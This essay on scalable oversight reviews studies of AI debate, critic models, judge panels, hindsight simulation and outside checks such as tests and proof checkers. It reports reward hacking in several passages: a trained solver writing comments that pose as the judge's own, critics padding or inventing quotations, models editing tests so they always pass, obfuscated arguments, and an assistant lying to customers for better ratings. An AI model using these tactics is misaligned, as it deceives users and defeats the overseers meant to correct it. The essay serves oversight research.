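Debate could let a judge settle a question they could never work out alone. Suppose one debater announces the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and the other says it is wrong. The first debater has to state the intermediate result after 512 steps. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the opponent picks a half that does. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds a single step remains, which the judge checks.

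*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the general result that, if the number of debate rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a judge can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes. The paper argues that research on overseeing powerful AI should nevertheless centre on learning. A judge's ability to certify the right answer does not show that training would produce a model that gives it.

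The halving method also needs an opponent that can locate the mistake. A debater could defend a false conclusion with an *obfuscated argument*, which has so many tangled steps that neither side knows which one is faulty. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false, but if it has to guess among 100 steps that all look sound, it has a one in a hundred chance of pointing the judge to the right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions a 2025 protocol that aims to make these arguments less effective, but its experiments use a simpler form of debate and do not test that protocol.

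Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the best-known debate experiment with language models, using the same collection of reading questions as Wen's team. Only the debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story. Each argued to a judge for one of two answers over three rounds, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the text. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

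| Judge | No help | One persuader | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive with best-of-n, keeping the arguments that a stand-in for the judge found most convincing. With one persuader, the AI judge's accuracy fell as the persuader improved. Accuracy has to fall eventually, because a persuader that defends the wrong answer half the time and always wins leaves the judge right half the time. With two debaters, accuracy rose, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

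The benefit depended partly on the quotation tool. Accuracy was lower when the debaters could offer only arguments, and Khan and colleagues point out that a debater without verified evidence could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael noted that the AI judge was also unusually easy to fool, since it believed the lone persuader about 90% of the time. A follow-up experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a judge with better-calibrated confidence and trained Llama models to debate against copies of themselves. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved, and Michael reports that the improvement was significant only with debate.

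In these experiments, the judge couldn't see the story, and two debaters with opposite aims are a good way to extract quotations from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. In most of them, including mathematics, science and logic, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat a lone persuader on all nine sets, but on those where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was at best slightly better than the judge answering alone.

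Kenton's team also let the lone model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a chatbot works. The model usually chose correctly, but the judge was about equally convinced when the model chose wrongly. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices and accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. More persuasive debaters improved the judge's accuracy only modestly, and the team did not train any models on the judge's verdicts.

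Two recent experiments used people as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for a series of tests on unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Judges first said which of two statements they believed, then read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy was roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Guessing would have scored 50%, so judges did worse than chance before the debates and modestly better afterward.

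Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style could decide a debate. They gave 369 people debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, rely on a logical fallacy, or build on an early impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right.

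Liu's team left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the fallacy. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The figure therefore measures the effect of well-chosen rhetoric that goes unanswered. In training, both debaters would have a reason to learn these tricks but could also learn to expose them.

### A critic

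Two rival answers suit a multiple-choice question better than an essay or a research plan. Much of the latest work instead has one model answer and a second model criticise the answer. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which such criticism helped human reviewers find flaws in summaries and programs, though the critics also reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

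Elasky and colleagues used AI judges, each weaker than the model it judged, on programming problems and abstract logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with having the first model defend its answer unopposed. The judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic gave the judge concrete evidence, such as an input that made a program fail, and Elasky and colleagues found that this did not lead to invented objections to right answers.

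In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge stopped checking the work once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. A critic therefore helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks its criticism.

Even a modest critic can change the direction of training. In the earlier worked example, the judge approved 90% of correct answers, 20% of plainly wrong ones and 99% of convincing wrong ones, so strong optimisation produced mostly convincing wrong answers. Suppose a critic exposes a share q of the convincing wrong answers and invents flaws in a share f of the correct ones, and the judge treats every criticised answer as plainly wrong. The approval rates become

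convincing wrong answers: 0.99 − 0.79q

correct answers: 0.90 − 0.70f

If the critic never invents flaws, correct answers get more approval than convincing wrong ones once it exposes about 11% of the latter. If it invents flaws in 10% of correct answers, it has to expose a little over 20%. Both figures assume that the critic's misses are random. If it always misses one type of wrong answer, that type keeps its 99% approval, and training will eventually favour it.

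In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in this way on competition-style mathematics. The judge, a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. One model learned both roles. Because mathematics has known answers, the researchers could measure accuracy without using it in training.

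| What supplied the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| The judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| A program comparing the answer with the known one | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The difference in best accuracy is small, but the last column matters more. When nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps its accuracy even if they train too long.

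Without a critic, the model learned to write comments that posed as the judge's own, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model exploited the judge even faster when the judge was shown two solutions and asked to pick the better one, as RLHF annotators usually are.

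The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer until it won nearly every time, because the judge favored longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this by default, and they prevented it by limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words. The limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Giving the solver a chance to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

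Instructions had little effect. Critics told to confirm correct solutions still learned during training to attack every solution. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem properly was an easier way to win.

Related experiments support the main result but also show its limits. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training with best-of-n selection. On ten programming problems, choosing the solutions that a weak judge liked best raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the critic's most effective attacks had no measurable further benefit. On a set of visual puzzles, choosing solutions by the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so a weak judge can sometimes be useful alone. The main analysis used only 28 questions, chosen because the model got them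 right less than 60% of the time, but the general trends were similar on 30 randomly chosen questions. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

### When judge and critic miss the same things

A panel of judges seems an obvious way to catch individual mistakes. Suppose each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the panel's error as

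ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Averaging three judges' scores cuts the variance to a third of a single judge's if their mistakes are unrelated, but only to 93% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.9. The paper tested every jury of three from the five best small language models it studied. The best jury judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top models mostly made the same mistakes.

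Letting AI judges discuss a case can also make correct judges switch to a wrong answer. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself, even when the correct minority was more confident. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. For people, weighting votes by confidence or a similar measure worked better, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

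The same debates affected single AI judges differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. The results from human judges therefore don't guarantee that the method will work with AI judges, which training would need because paying people to judge millions of answers would be too expensive.

A critic can miss the same flaws as the model it criticises, especially if they are the same model, as in Kenton's experiment, so those flaws go unmentioned. Companies that use an older model to judge its successor face a similar problem, because both may have learned from much the same text.

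### Hindsight

Judges also make mistakes about the future. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) corrects for this by having the customer rate the assistant only after a language model has simulated the outcome of the purchase.

Let s be a possible state of the facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and U(s) the customer's benefit from their decision if s is true. The two ratings then estimate

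rating now: sum over s of b(s | conversation) × U(s)

rating with hindsight: sum over s of P(s) × U(s)

Here b is the customer's belief after the conversation and P is the simulator's forecast. The assistant can change b by talking, but it cannot change P because the conversation is not an input to the simulator.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none on sale has 8K. On the scale used earlier, buying an unsuitable television is worth −1, buying the right one at the best price is worth 1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant falsely claims that one has 8K and the customer is 90% sure it does, the purchase looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so lying earns a better rating than honesty. With hindsight, the customer rates the same purchase −1, below the 0 for buying nothing, so honesty earns the better rating.

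During training with hindsight, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. In the trial with 200 shoppers, customers' immediate ratings of the assistant trained this way reflected how well they had done. The effect carried over weakly to tasks outside the shop. On tests of whether a model makes things up, where higher is better, the original model scored 0.44, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained with hindsight 0.50.

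In the shop, outcomes were easy to simulate because the product either met the customer's requirement or did not. *RLHS* acknowledges that asking a simulator one simple question may not be enough for decisions with many later stages, such as a change of career.

They also argue that the simulator can be the AI system's own model of the world, even an inaccurate one, because the assistant has no incentive to distort it. But the assistant can still exploit a mistake it didn't cause. If the simulator wrongly predicts that every cheap television will last ten years, training will teach the assistant to recommend cheap televisions. And if a company kept training the simulator on ratings that depend on its own forecasts, those forecasts might also become more optimistic. The method therefore protects against an assistant that gives customers false hopes, but only as far as the simulator is accurate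 and separate from the assistant.

### An outside check

An answer key produced the most accurate model in Kenton's 2026 experiment, and persuasion has no effect on an answer key. When such a check measures exactly what people want, stronger optimisation cannot raise the score without raising quality, but most checks measure only part of what people want.

The usual check for a program is a set of tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that even a slightly misconfigured training environment often leads AI systems to edit the tests so that they always pass. Developers can prevent this by keeping the tests out of the model's reach, though a faulty program can still pass incomplete tests.

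Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, so a tangled argument has no advantage over a clear one. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Checking only the final answer, as Kenton's team did, is weaker because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was also much larger with the answer key than with the AI judge, and the researchers do not yet know why.

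Measured outcomes can replace a judge's opinion when they arrive soon and the system cannot alter the records, as with the profits of the simulated business described earlier. Kenton and colleagues say that no such check exists for tasks such as summarizing long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Developers most need a better judge for these tasks, but nobody has yet shown that debate training works on them. A judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one in these tasks than in mathematics.

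An outside check can help even if it settles only part of a dispute. The quotation tool in Khan's experiments showed whether quoted words appeared in the story, but the judge still had to decide what they meant. If a critic says a program fails on an empty list, anyone can run the program on one to check. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence of this sort, such as simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. Critics can offer less of this evidence for a research plan or for advice about a quarrel, where people often disagree about what is likely or what matters.
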